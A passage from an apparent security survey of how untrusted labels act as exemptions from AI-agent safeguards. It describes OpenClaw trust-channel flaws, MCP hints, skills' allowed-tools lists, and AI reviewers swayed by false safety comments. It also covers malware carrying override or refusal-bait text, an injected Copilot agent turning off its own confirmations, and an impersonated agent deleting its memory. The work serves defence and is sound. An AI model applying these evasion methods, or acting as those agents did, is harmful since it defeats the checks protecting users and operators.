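| Answers preferred (AlpacaFarm) | 31.4–37.7% | 25.3–31.1% | 31.0–41.7% |

LTBD is about as secure as StruQ here and does less harm to the answers. The position of the delimiters matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 using only the first term of the formula, 23.08% of the AlpacaFarm attacks succeeded with all four delimiters at the start of the prompt, compared with 0.48% with the delimiters at the boundaries.

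Zhao and colleagues also tested forgery by an attacker who knew the four delimiters and placed imitations of them around the injected instruction in five arrangements. The attack's highest success rate was 0.48% on two of the models and 0% on the others. The researchers argue that the protection comes from the learned numbers at the real boundaries, so an imitation doesn't automatically have the same effect.

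This is encouraging, but the training set included the same five arrangements, so the test shows only that the models learned to resist the kinds of forgery they were trained on. An attacker who tries a different arrangement, or uses a program to search for one, might succeed more often. Adding the delimiters also requires access to the model's vocabulary, so customers of a hosted model can't do it themselves.

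### When the host applies the wrong label

An attacker doesn't have to forge a trusted label if the software that runs the agent applies one to the attacker's text. OpenClaw reports events to the model in a trusted channel labeled "System:". In April 2026, its developers fixed several flaws that had let outside input into that channel.

GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) concerns wake hooks, which let another program send the agent a message. OpenClaw could put that message in the trusted channel instead of treating it as an untrusted event. The sender had to authenticate, but authentication shows only which program delivered the text, not who wrote it. OpenClaw's documentation warns that hook messages are untrusted even when they come from systems the operator controls, because they can carry text from emails or web pages.

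The other flaws had the same effect. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes how OpenClaw promoted output from background processes to trusted events, which could influence the agent's later turns. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this flaw and the one in wake hooks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026), rated critical, an attacker could supply a hook name that OpenClaw queued as a trusted event. Version 2026.4.10 fixed that. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026), OpenClaw lost the "untrusted" label on a scheduled job's output when an outside request had triggered the job. Version 2026.4.20 fixed this flaw.

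These are ordinary programming mistakes that developers can fix completely, though nobody can promise a complete fix for imitation markers. But text can enter an agent's prompt by many routes, and developers have to label every one correctly. It would be safer for the software to treat all text as untrusted unless specific code grants it trust, so that a forgotten route would cause an inconvenience instead of a vulnerability.

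OpenClaw used to copy the name of its working folder into the system prompt without cleaning it. According to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), control characters in the name could break the prompt's structure and introduce instructions. An attacker would first have to get OpenClaw to run in a folder with such a name. Version 2026.2.15 fixed the flaw.

Sometimes the host applies no label. Yohann Sillam, a researcher at the security company Imperva, found that OpenClaw wrapped web content in markers but inserted shared contacts and locations directly into the prompt. Imperva's *WP Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes a successful attack hidden in a contact's name. The messaging app showed only the beginning of the name, so the user couldn't see the instruction, but the model received the full name. As with Bellovin's evil bit, the missing warning label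 worked as an exemption. The Hacker News' *New attacks trick OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that version 2026.4.23 fixed the flaw.

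## Safety labels and permissions that tools, skills and repositories give themselves

Agents also rely on labels that describe software. A tool can come with a claim that it only reads data, a skill with a list of commands it may run, and a code repository (the folder that holds a project's files) with settings for any agent that opens it. The software's author usually writes these labels. If the program running the agent drops a safeguard because of a label, that label is an exemption marker.

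That safeguard is often a confirmation prompt, which shows the user the agent's next action and waits for approval. Like other detectors, prompts raise false alarms, because most of the actions they interrupt are harmless. *allowed-tools*, a tip sheet for GitHub's command-line agent Copilot CLI, criticizes having to click "Yes" 13 times in a single run of a skill. Users who face that many prompts may stop reading them, so developers look for ways to skip the unnecessary ones.

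### The four hints in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client on the agent's side calls a server's tools. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach annotations to each tool. These are a display name and four yes-or-no hints, as the protocol's maintainers described in March 2026.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
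| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things and bring in outside content. This avoids the flaw in Bellovin's evil bit, which let through any packet whose sender left the bit unset. Many servers supply no annotations, though, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

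Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files, and the agent chooses a tool that deletes them. If the server marks the tool as destructive, the client lists the files and asks for confirmation. If the server marks it as read-only, a client that relies on the hint deletes the files without asking. The protocol does not compare the hint with what the tool does.

### What use is a hint from a stranger?

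The protocol's designers saw this problem when they discussed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display name.

As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them.

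This leaves open how a client knows which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. The rule against trusting claims from untrusted servers therefore has little effect in those clients. A user who installs a server to try one tool also accepts its claims about all its other tools, probably without realising it.

Hints are more useful when the same organisation runs both the client and the server. A company that writes its own MCP servers and restricts access to them can reasonably skip the approval prompt for tools marked read-only, much as a programming team can trust suppression comments in its own code. A hint can also be one input to a policy that checks other evidence, such as a rule that blocks tools with outside connections once the agent has read private data. Some false annotations, such as a misleading display name, are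 a nuisance but do little harm because they don't switch off a check by themselves.

The maintainers distinguish between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which something enforces. They argue that an annotation that is valuable only when true should be a contract and belongs in the software that grants access or runs the tool. That seems right, but the read-only hint fails this test in its best-known use, skipping a confirmation. Skipping makes sense only if the tool really is read-only, and the maintainers say that no one should act on such a hint from an untrusted server.

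If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, a client can safely believe it, because the worst result is an unnecessary confirmation prompt. Other labels that raise suspicion are also safe to believe.

Even an accurate hint describes only one tool, while the danger often comes from several tools together. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's email, which is accurately labeled "read-only" because it changes nothing. But the software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent is exposed to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An email search can supply the private data, and it can also supply the untrusted content if strangers can write to the user. The safety of the search then depends on whether another tool in the same session can send messages.

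### The proposal to label what tools return

A proposal called SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would extend annotations from tools to the data they return. Morrow's summary from November 2025, which appears in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, content from outside systems and signs of malicious activity. Clients would carry the labels forward as the agent continued to work. Under the proposed rules, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall:

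level after a call = max(level before the call, level of the result)

A server therefore couldn't make a session look safe again by labelling its own output harmless. It could still fail to label a dangerous result, so the client would also need its own evidence of risk, such as the fact that the tool reads public web pages.

SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol standard. The April 2026 charter of an interest group that discusses annotations listed it as a draft, and a July copy of the protocol's documentation still listed it as a draft. As of 28 November 2026, it was not on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. The interest group can make recommendations but can't change the specification.

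### A category that came with the call

OpenClaw's client for the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects agents to other programs, had a flaw because it trusted this kind of label. The client asked the user before most tool calls but automatically approved some that only read or searched.

GitHub's *OpenClaw ACP client has permission auto-approval bypass via untrusted tool metadata* (2026) explains that the client recognised read-only tool calls, which it approved without a prompt, partly by a "kind" field that came with the call. According to the security company Miggo, the client checked this field first and, if it was missing, looked for words in the tool's name that suggested what the tool did. A malicious server controlled both the field and the name, so it could pass off another kind of tool as read-only. The client also didn't reliably restrict reading to the user's working folder,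 so even a tool that did only read could open private files elsewhere on the computer without a prompt.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.23, and GitHub published the advisory on 27 February 2026. In simplified form, the repair changed the rule for automatic approval:

before: the call is labelled as reading, or the tool's name suggests it

after: the tool is on a fixed list of core tools and, if it reads a file, the file is inside the working folder

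The client now checks the file's location itself instead of relying on the "kind" field, so a false label can't change the result. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.23* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32898.

But a list of trusted tools works only if the client can correctly identify the tool. Email allowlists have the same problem when they check a "From" address that the sender wrote. In a second advisory, published on 26 March, GitHub (2026) reports that a call to OpenClaw's client could identify its tool in three places: the metadata, the raw input and the title. When these differed, the client could rely on the raw input, which could be forged. Since version 2026.3.22, the client doesn't automatically approve a call if they conflict. This is a sensible fix, but agreement between the three is good evidence of the tool's identity only if the sender can't write all of them.

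### Skills that rate their own risk

Skills have similar labels. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers them under "Insecure Metadata" (AST04) in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). A skill's name, description, author, permissions and risk tier are text that its author supplies, and OWASP warns that nothing validates them. An author can give a destructive skill the tier L0, meaning safe, or declare that a skill doesn't use the network when one of its scripts contacts an outside server.

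People use this information to decide what to install, and an agent that installs skills may use it too. OWASP cites skills on ClawHub with names such as "Google Calendar Integration" that had no connection with the companies they named. It also cites a study of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. Of these, 73.2% had features hidden from the user, but the study doesn't show how many declared a false risk tier.

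OWASP recommends comparing a skill's risk tier with the permissions it requests. This catches careless authors and dishonest ones who forget to make the two match, but not authors who understate both. OWASP also recommends a stronger check, which is to run the skill in an isolated test environment before publication and compare its behaviour with its declared permissions. This can still miss skills that, as OWASP describes, behave well under test and become malicious only for a certain user or after a certain date.

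A declaration is much more useful if the operator's software enforces it. If a skill declares that it doesn't need the network, the operator can run it without network access. The skill still works normally if the declaration is true, and a false declaration no longer helps because the skill can't connect. In the MCP maintainers' terms, enforcement turns the declaration from a hint into a contract. A risk tier such as "safe" is harder to enforce because it is a judgement about the whole skill and doesn't correspond to any single restriction.

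OWASP's own material is inconsistent about how far to rely on the tier. *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse*, from OWASP, proposes a common format for skill descriptions and lists as a benefit that the risk tier allows automated policies "without per-skill review". If such a policy admits every L0 skill, the author's rating becomes an exemption from review. Researchers at the security company Adversa AI reviewed the list before OWASP published version 1.0 on 17 August 2026, and the company's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* instead describes the risk tier as an untrusted assertion by the author. Operators should treat it that way and use it only to add checks.

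OWASP's proposed *Universal Skill Format v1.0* also has a place for the result of a security scan, including the scanner's version, the date and the verdict. It specifies that skills for production use should carry a signature. As with DKIM, a signature shows only who vouches for the content, so it helps here only if it comes from the scanner's operator or a registry that checked the result.

Labels can also disappear when a skill moves between products. Adversa AI gives the example of a skill labelled L3, a high risk tier, that someone converts to a format with no risk-tier field. The conversion removes an accurate warning, and a product that treats unlabelled skills as ordinary will give the skill no extra scrutiny. MCP's cautious defaults would be a better model.

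### Skills that approve their own tools

A risk tier has an effect only if someone's policy uses it. The `allowed-tools` field is more direct, because in some products it grants permission. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the common format for skills, describes the field as a list of tools "pre-approved to run", but calls it experimental and warns that support varies. Willison (2025) considers the specification as a whole "quite heavily under-specified" and quotes its example, which lists a tool for reading files and all commands of two programs, git and jq. Programmers use git to record and share versions of their code, so approving every git command allows harmless ones that show a project's history, but also ones that discard work or send code to another server.

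According to the tip sheet mentioned earlier, Copilot CLI runs the listed tools without prompting the user but still prompts before running others. *Lesson 03*, from an independent course on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes the same effect in that agent. The approval lasts while the skill is running, and the lesson's rationale is that the user consented by invoking the skill.

That account is fair when a user types the name of a familiar skill. It is weaker when the agent chooses the skill. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can load skills automatically when they are relevant, so the user may have asked only for a task, without knowing which skill would handle it or which tools that skill had approved.

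Claude Code first asks whether the user trusts a project's folder, and according to *Lesson 03*, a project skill's `allowed-tools` list takes effect only after the user accepts. Anthropic requires the same acceptance before a project's skill can load as a plugin, which can also include agents and MCP servers. But the question is about the whole folder, so a user who wants to work on the code may accept without opening the skill file.

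Docker's agent uses almost the same name, `allowed_tools`, for a restriction. Some skills run as separate sub-agents, and the field limits each sub-agent to the listed tools that the main agent already has. If an author lists too many tools, the restriction at worst has no effect. That makes the field safer for strangers to write, but an operator who knows it from Docker could badly misread the same list in Claude Code, where it removes permission prompts.

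Malicious skills don't seem to be the main cause of known accidents with coding agents. Adversa AI catalogued nine public incidents between June 2025 and July 2026, and none involved a malicious skill. The damage came from legitimate tools with too much authority, and in at least three cases the permission system was on but failed to prevent it. The sample is small, but it suggests that an overly broad `allowed-tools` list is a risk even when its author is honest.

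### Settings that come with a repository

Coding agents often read a settings file from the project they are working on, which lets a team share preferences such as which commands the agent may run without asking. But a project written by a stranger comes with settings chosen by that stranger. Some skill scanners' settings files have the same problem, but the consequences can be worse with an agent because the settings can affect what it runs.

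Claude Code's trust question is meant to stop a stranger's settings from taking effect without the user's agreement. A flaw, CVE-2025-59536, bypassed it. According to OWASP, a malicious repository's settings could make Claude Code run commands as soon as the user opened the project, before any dialog appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111 in October 2025, and a related one, CVE-2026-21852, in version 2.0.65 in January 2026. OWASP notes that months passed between fix and public disclosure, so users who hadn't updated didn't know they were at risk.

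OWASP's general advice is to treat such settings files as executable code. In practice, an agent should get the user's agreement before it reads anything from the folder that can start a program, redirect the agent's connections or relax its approvals. Listing what the settings would change in the request for agreement would also help, because a user might trust a project enough to read its code but not enough to let it run commands.

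GitHub Copilot had a different flaw, CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025. Copilot's agent could edit files in the project, including the editor's settings file, where one setting turned off the agent's confirmation prompts. Injected text in something the agent read could persuade it to change that setting and so exempt itself from confirmation, after which it could run commands without asking. The project therefore didn't have to contain the dangerous setting when the user opened it.

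A trust prompt shown when the project opens can't prevent this, because the agent itself makes the change later. The agent must either be unable to change the settings that control its approvals or need a person's confirmation for each change. The problem isn't limited to Copilot. In *Caging the Agents*, an account of securing nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, Maiti (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents can edit the files that contain their own operating instructions. Adversa AI recommends blocking changes to such files unless the operator has explicitly allowed them.

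### A display name as proof of ownership

Agents that receive messages also have to decide who may give them orders. Maiti cites a test from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) in which an agent relied on a label that anyone could write. The researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory setting. One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a user called Chris and took messages on the chat service Discord.

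A researcher who was not the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which Discord assigns and keeps the same when the name changes, was not the owner's, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. Ash judged ownership mainly by the display name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. The researcher was also able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access.

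Ash could see both the display name and the user ID, but the sender controlled only the name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions, so that it can check the sender's ID against it in every channel. They add that this works only on Discord and that other services may not offer an equally stable identifier. The case is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often an agent would make this mistake. Ash's refusal in the original channel shows that it could use the ID, though it didn't do so consistently.

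Maiti proposes a "trusted metadata envelope" as a defence. The software that runs the agent wraps each incoming message in a record of the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the route. The agent is instructed to rely only on this record for identity and authority, to treat display names as untrusted, and to ignore anything in a message that looks like metadata. With this defence, Ash would have received the researcher's real identity with the first message in the new channel.

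The sender doesn't write the envelope, which is a clear improvement. But the model still has to read it and act on it, and a convincing imitation inside the message might mislead the model, as with the boundary markers described earlier. Maiti describes the envelope as "cryptographically structured", but calls its layer of defences the most brittle of four because it relies on the model following instructions. The other three layers limit which files, passwords and network addresses an agent can reach, even if the model is misled. They would reduce the damage an impostor could do, but Maiti's comparison of attacks and defences lists the envelope as the only defence against impersonation itself.

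The user ID could give firmer protection if an ordinary program compared it with the owner's before allowing a shutdown or a change of administrator. Then, even if the model was wrong about who was speaking, it could not hand over control.

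## Claims of safety addressed to an AI reviewer

An exemption marker aimed at a language model needs no fixed form, unlike a suppression comment. A model that reviews code reads the whole file, including comments, so any sentence that leads it to label the code safe can work as a marker.

Operators can't simply discard claims of safety, because honest ones are useful. A comment may explain that a suspicious-looking function runs only in tests, or that another part of the program has already checked the input. Taking true comments into account reduces false alarms, but a reviewer that relies on a false one may dismiss a real vulnerability.

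Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, point out that researchers usually treat a detector's verdict as a function of the code alone, although in practice it also depends on the text around the code:

assumed: verdict = f(code)

actual: verdict = f(code, context)

The context can include a description of the change, the author's name or the results of other tools.

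### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured which claims language models accept when they audit code. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

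In most audits, the model received the function and notes from an analyser, a conventional program that Liu and Gao wrote for the study. For each risky operation, such as reading from a position in an array, the analyser lists the conditions that hold at that point and what the function fails to guarantee. Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes, either by claiming that a vulnerable function contained a check it lacked (a false assurance) or by claiming that a repaired function lacked a check it contained (a false alarm). One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code only returned an error value, so a model could have discovered that the claim was false by reading that line.

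Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a note's truth from the effect of its presence. The table shows the results for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, with true notes → with false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, with true notes → with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
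| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found when given true notes. The reverse happened with only one function. The drop in detection was slightly larger for deepseek-v4-pro, but it is based on 29 functions and could be due to chance. In a later test of seven more models, false assurances significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 points.

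False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and in two they raised it. A false alarm seems to direct the model to the right line, where it finds the check reported missing in the note. Showing the models every true note raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance.

### A measure that allows for suspicious models

Accuracy can hide how far a model defers to the notes. A model that flags nearly every function will still flag most vulnerable ones after a false assurance, and a false alarm can hardly make it flag more. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

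assurance shift = P(safe, given false assurances) − P(safe, given true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given false alarms) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be similar and the asymmetry would be near zero. For the seven later models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so false alarms pushed verdicts away from what the alarms claimed. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24.

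Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations. They wrote down their prediction and analysis before running the other seven, which makes the result for those seven more convincing, although they published the record only afterwards.

### Why models accept assurances

The models' answers suggest this happens because a model told that a check is missing looks for it, while a model told that the check is there tends not to look. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. One exception was qwen-plus, which disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms. False assurances also did not mislead it in the first set of functions, though they lowered its score by 11 points in a later set.

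An alternative explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent can mean reading the whole function. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate call to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could expose most false assurances when asked, but often didn't check them during an audit. Difficulty still played some part. In 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 pairs and every false assurance in 36.

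The study measures how much models defer to an analyser's notes, not how well they resist attacks. The prompt told the models that the analysis was exact for the function's own code, so the notes had the operator's endorsement, which a stranger's comment would not have. The functions were also short, and the models saw them in isolation.

The finding applies most directly to operators whose systems pass one tool's conclusions to a language model. Even without an attacker, a bug or an outdated result can cause an analyser to report wrongly that a path is safe. A model is less likely to check these reports of safety than the analyser's warnings, though operators tend to worry about false alarms.

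### Instructions and separate checks

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be sceptical. Liu and Gao tried rewording each assurance as a claim that the model still had to verify. When the assurances were false, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82%, and the result looked statistically strong. On a new set of functions, the same wording raised the rate only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They had chosen the wording because it did best of four on the first set, so its initial success was probably partly luck.

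Asking the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note gave a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant. Printing the cited line next to the note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

Checking the claims separately worked better. One call to the model compares each claim with the code and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. A second call audits the function, with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao chose this method using one set of functions, then tested it once on another. For deepseek-chat, detection when the claims were false rose from 54% to 66%, and accuracy when they were true did not change. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

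Listing the refuted claims seems to matter, because deleting them without comment gave about half the improvement on the development set. The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short.

The checking call also wrongly refuted 45% of the true concerns (notes that warn of a possible problem), but only 2% of the true assurances. These errors did not reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy in the final test. With true notes, qwen-plus's detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by five percentage points, though the drop may not be real. An operator could reasonably use the check only to strike out assurances and leave every warning in place.

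### Context from outside the file

Shahriar and colleagues studied broader cues than claims about particular lines of code. They gave eight models the same code in three programming languages and varied only the surrounding text. Some versions attributed the code to different people, such as a senior security engineer or a junior developer. Others changed the wording of the task or reported an earlier verdict on the code.

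All eight models were susceptible, meaning their verdicts differed between reassuring and alarming versions of the context. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The operator normally writes the task, so outsiders have less control over its wording, the cue with the largest effect, than over what a reviewer reads about the author or earlier scans.

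Reassuring context usually made the models flag less code and alarming context made them flag more, but some models reacted the opposite way to the author's reputation or an earlier verdict. Alarming context increased correct findings and false alarms by similar amounts, so it did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Models also often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw. An operator therefore gains little by describing every contributor as untrustworthy. Shahriar and colleagues also found that context generally had more effect on vulnerabilities that take reasoning to spot than on those with an obvious pattern.

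These results differ from Liu and Gao's, in which false alarms often made models clear the code. This is probably because a model can look for a missing check on a particular line, but can't verify from the code whether a junior developer really wrote it.

Attackers can exploit AI reviewers' dependence on context. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that a proposed change's description can sway AI reviewers, although blunt attempts backfired. Hiding the descriptions restored detection in every affected case. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that false claims in comments could hide most vulnerabilities from four AI detectors. Removing unverifiable comments before the review kept evasion below 3%, while instructions to distrust comments did little.

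### Claims that models did not believe

Other tests found a much smaller effect. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added comments intended to stop a reviewer from reporting the flaw, such as claims that a security team had approved the code. Eight models reviewed each program with and without these comments. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without the comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. Across all eight models, the change in detection rate ranged from −4 to +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

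The test was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a fall of ten points, but it might have missed a fall of two or three. The conditions also favoured the reviewers. The programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained one known flaw that conventional scanners could detect. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to any model.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried a plain, fixed comment saying that the code was safe at the vulnerable point. It changed the verdict in 2.6% to 17.3% of cases, depending on the detector. Their results are therefore compatible with Thornton's. A fixed comment like this usually fails, but operators can't assume that every attacker will use one.

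Thornton's results are more encouraging about instructions. Telling the models to treat comments as untrusted reduced the number of vulnerabilities they missed because of the comments from 14 to 4. The numbers are small, and the comments were again fixed. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including, but the other studies give good reason not to rely on it.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 100 scripts that the company knew to be malicious or abusive. Cloudflare added varying numbers of comments telling AI systems that the code was safe. A modest number of comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. But when comments made up more than a quarter of the file, detection reached 99%, because the models treated so much reassurance as a sign of fraud.

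File size affected detection far more than the comments did. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without the comments. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' limits, so some models may not have received all the malicious code, but it reports that models also missed malicious code in files that fit whole. A reviewer should report how much of a file it read, and a "safe" verdict on part of a file should not count for the rest.

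### Removing the claims before the review

Deleting comments before the analysis, as Cloudflare recommends, prevents claims in them from persuading the model. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat detected 93% of the vulnerabilities with the deceptive comments in place but only 89% after Thornton removed them. That evidence is weak because DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on the original programs without comments, and Thornton's main analysis treats the same four-point difference as statistically insignificant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the comments removed.

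Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject deleting all comments because honest ones can help a reviewer. Their filter uses a separate language model to identify comments that a reader could not verify from the code, and removes only those. The filter also reads untrusted text, and they did not test it against comments written to get past it, so the 3% figure may be too optimistic.

An AI reviewer can avoid choosing between keeping and deleting comments by reviewing the code both ways and keeping every finding from either review. A false comment can then suppress a finding in only one of the reviews. In Thornton's tests, this method detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 93.2% after deleting the comments. It takes twice as many calls and keeps any false alarms that the comments would have resolved.

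Thornton got the best result, 96.9%, by running a conventional scanner first and asking the model to verify its findings. This fits Liu and Gao's observation that models check alarms. But conventional scanners could detect every flaw in Thornton's programs, so the improvement would probably be smaller on ordinary code.

Deleting comments makes sense for program code, which runs the same without them, but not for a skill or an email, where the reviewer has to judge the prose. An agent follows the sentences in a skill, so a reviewer that skipped them would miss the instructions that could do harm.

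### Reassurances found in malware

Attackers have begun to include messages to AI reviewers in their code. In December 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The package posed as an extension of a popular ESLint plugin and stole passwords and access keys from people who installed it. It also contained an instruction to disregard prior knowledge and accept the code as legitimate. The program never used this text, so its only plausible purpose was to influence an AI scanner.

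Koi Security says it doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any security tool. The Hacker News reported 18,988 downloads and found the package still available, but neither fact shows that the sentence worked. A public security project had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and npm had not removed it. Vulnerability databases listed only that version, so users of later ones got no warning. These ordinary failures are enough to explain why the package was still available.

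The sentence helped expose the package, because Koi Security's scanner looks for text that tries to manipulate AI tools. Developers of legitimate programs have little reason to tell an AI scanner what to conclude. Such a sentence is a good reason for someone to inspect a file, but it doesn't prove that the file is malicious, because a security guide or a scanner's test files might quote one, as the ClawHub skill does.

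In March 2026, Cloudflare found a similar case among scripts for disguising internet traffic, which some users had uploaded to its platform for running small programs. One script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages. The discovery prompted Cloudflare's experiment, which suggests that so much repetition was more likely to raise suspicion than to prevent it.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

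An attacker may be able to stop an AI reviewer from analyzing code without persuading it that the code is safe. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, JFrog security researcher David Cohen (2026) describes a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file opens with text that makes no claim of safety but resembles material AI models refuse to discuss. This text is apparently meant to make the model refuse the whole request, so that the scanner never gets an analysis of the malicious code further down.

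Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's safety filter blocked the response in every setting he tried, and Gemini's blocked it when he called the model from a program but not when he used the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run version of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In some blocked cases, the model began to describe the malware before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. These tests covered particular products in mid-2026 and did not measure how often the method worked against scanners in use.

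A refusal becomes an exemption only if the scanner treats it as one. The difference lies in a single rule:

unsafe: accept the file unless the verdict is "harmful"

safer: accept the file only if the verdict is "safe"

Letting a file through when the verdict is missing is unsafe. A safer rule sends the file to another check or to a person, and does the same after a timeout or a garbled answer. Cloudflare found that very large numbers of comments made some of the strongest models return answers in the wrong format, which could also leave an automatic scanner without a verdict.

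Cohen also advises operators to keep running checks that don't use AI. The package was presented as containing only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a script during installation. A simple rule can detect that contradiction regardless of what is written in the file.

### A floor under the model's verdict

Adversa AI tested eight open-source skill scanners. One of them, skillcop, relies entirely on a language model to detect malicious skills. It copies the skill's text straight into the model's prompt, with nothing to isolate it from the scanner's own instructions. Adversa AI changed skillcop's verdict on a malicious skill from critical to clean by adding text to the skill. The scanner's default model resisted a simple attempt but not a more elaborate one.

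Adversa AI recommends isolating untrusted text in the prompt and putting a severity floor beneath the model. Fixed rules examine the file separately, and the model can't lower their serious findings. Let r be the severity that the rules assign and m the severity that the model assigns, on a scale from none to critical:

if r is high or critical: final severity = the higher of r and m

otherwise: final severity = m

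The model can still raise any severity and dismiss minor findings. But if the rules rate a skill critical and the model rates it clean, the result stays critical.

Suppose fixed rules would give 60 of 100 malicious skills a serious finding and the model alone would catch 90. If every skill contains a claim that persuades the model, a scanner that gives the model the last word blocks none of them. With the floor, it still blocks 60. The other 40 get through because the floor doesn't make the model any harder to persuade.

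Several products work this way, at least in part. According to Adversa AI, NVIDIA's SkillSpector keeps serious findings from its fixed rules even after its model filters the results. NVIDIA advises users to block the release of a skill with a high or critical finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. Project Navi's *Scoring Rubric* describes a code checker whose rules can fail a change even if the model gives it a high score. The checker's general profile turns these rules off, so an operator has to choose a security profile to get this protection.

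An example application from the software company Temporal uses the same idea to moderate content. Its fixed rules can change the model's verdict only to "block", and the program keeps the model's original verdict. A reviewer can therefore read the files that the model rated safe but the rules blocked, and learn whether these are more often false alarms or successful deceptions.

A floor brings back some of the false alarms that operators wanted the model to remove, so a person has to review them. Rust's "forbid" level has the same trade-off. The floor works best with a few narrow rules for behaviour that is rarely legitimate.

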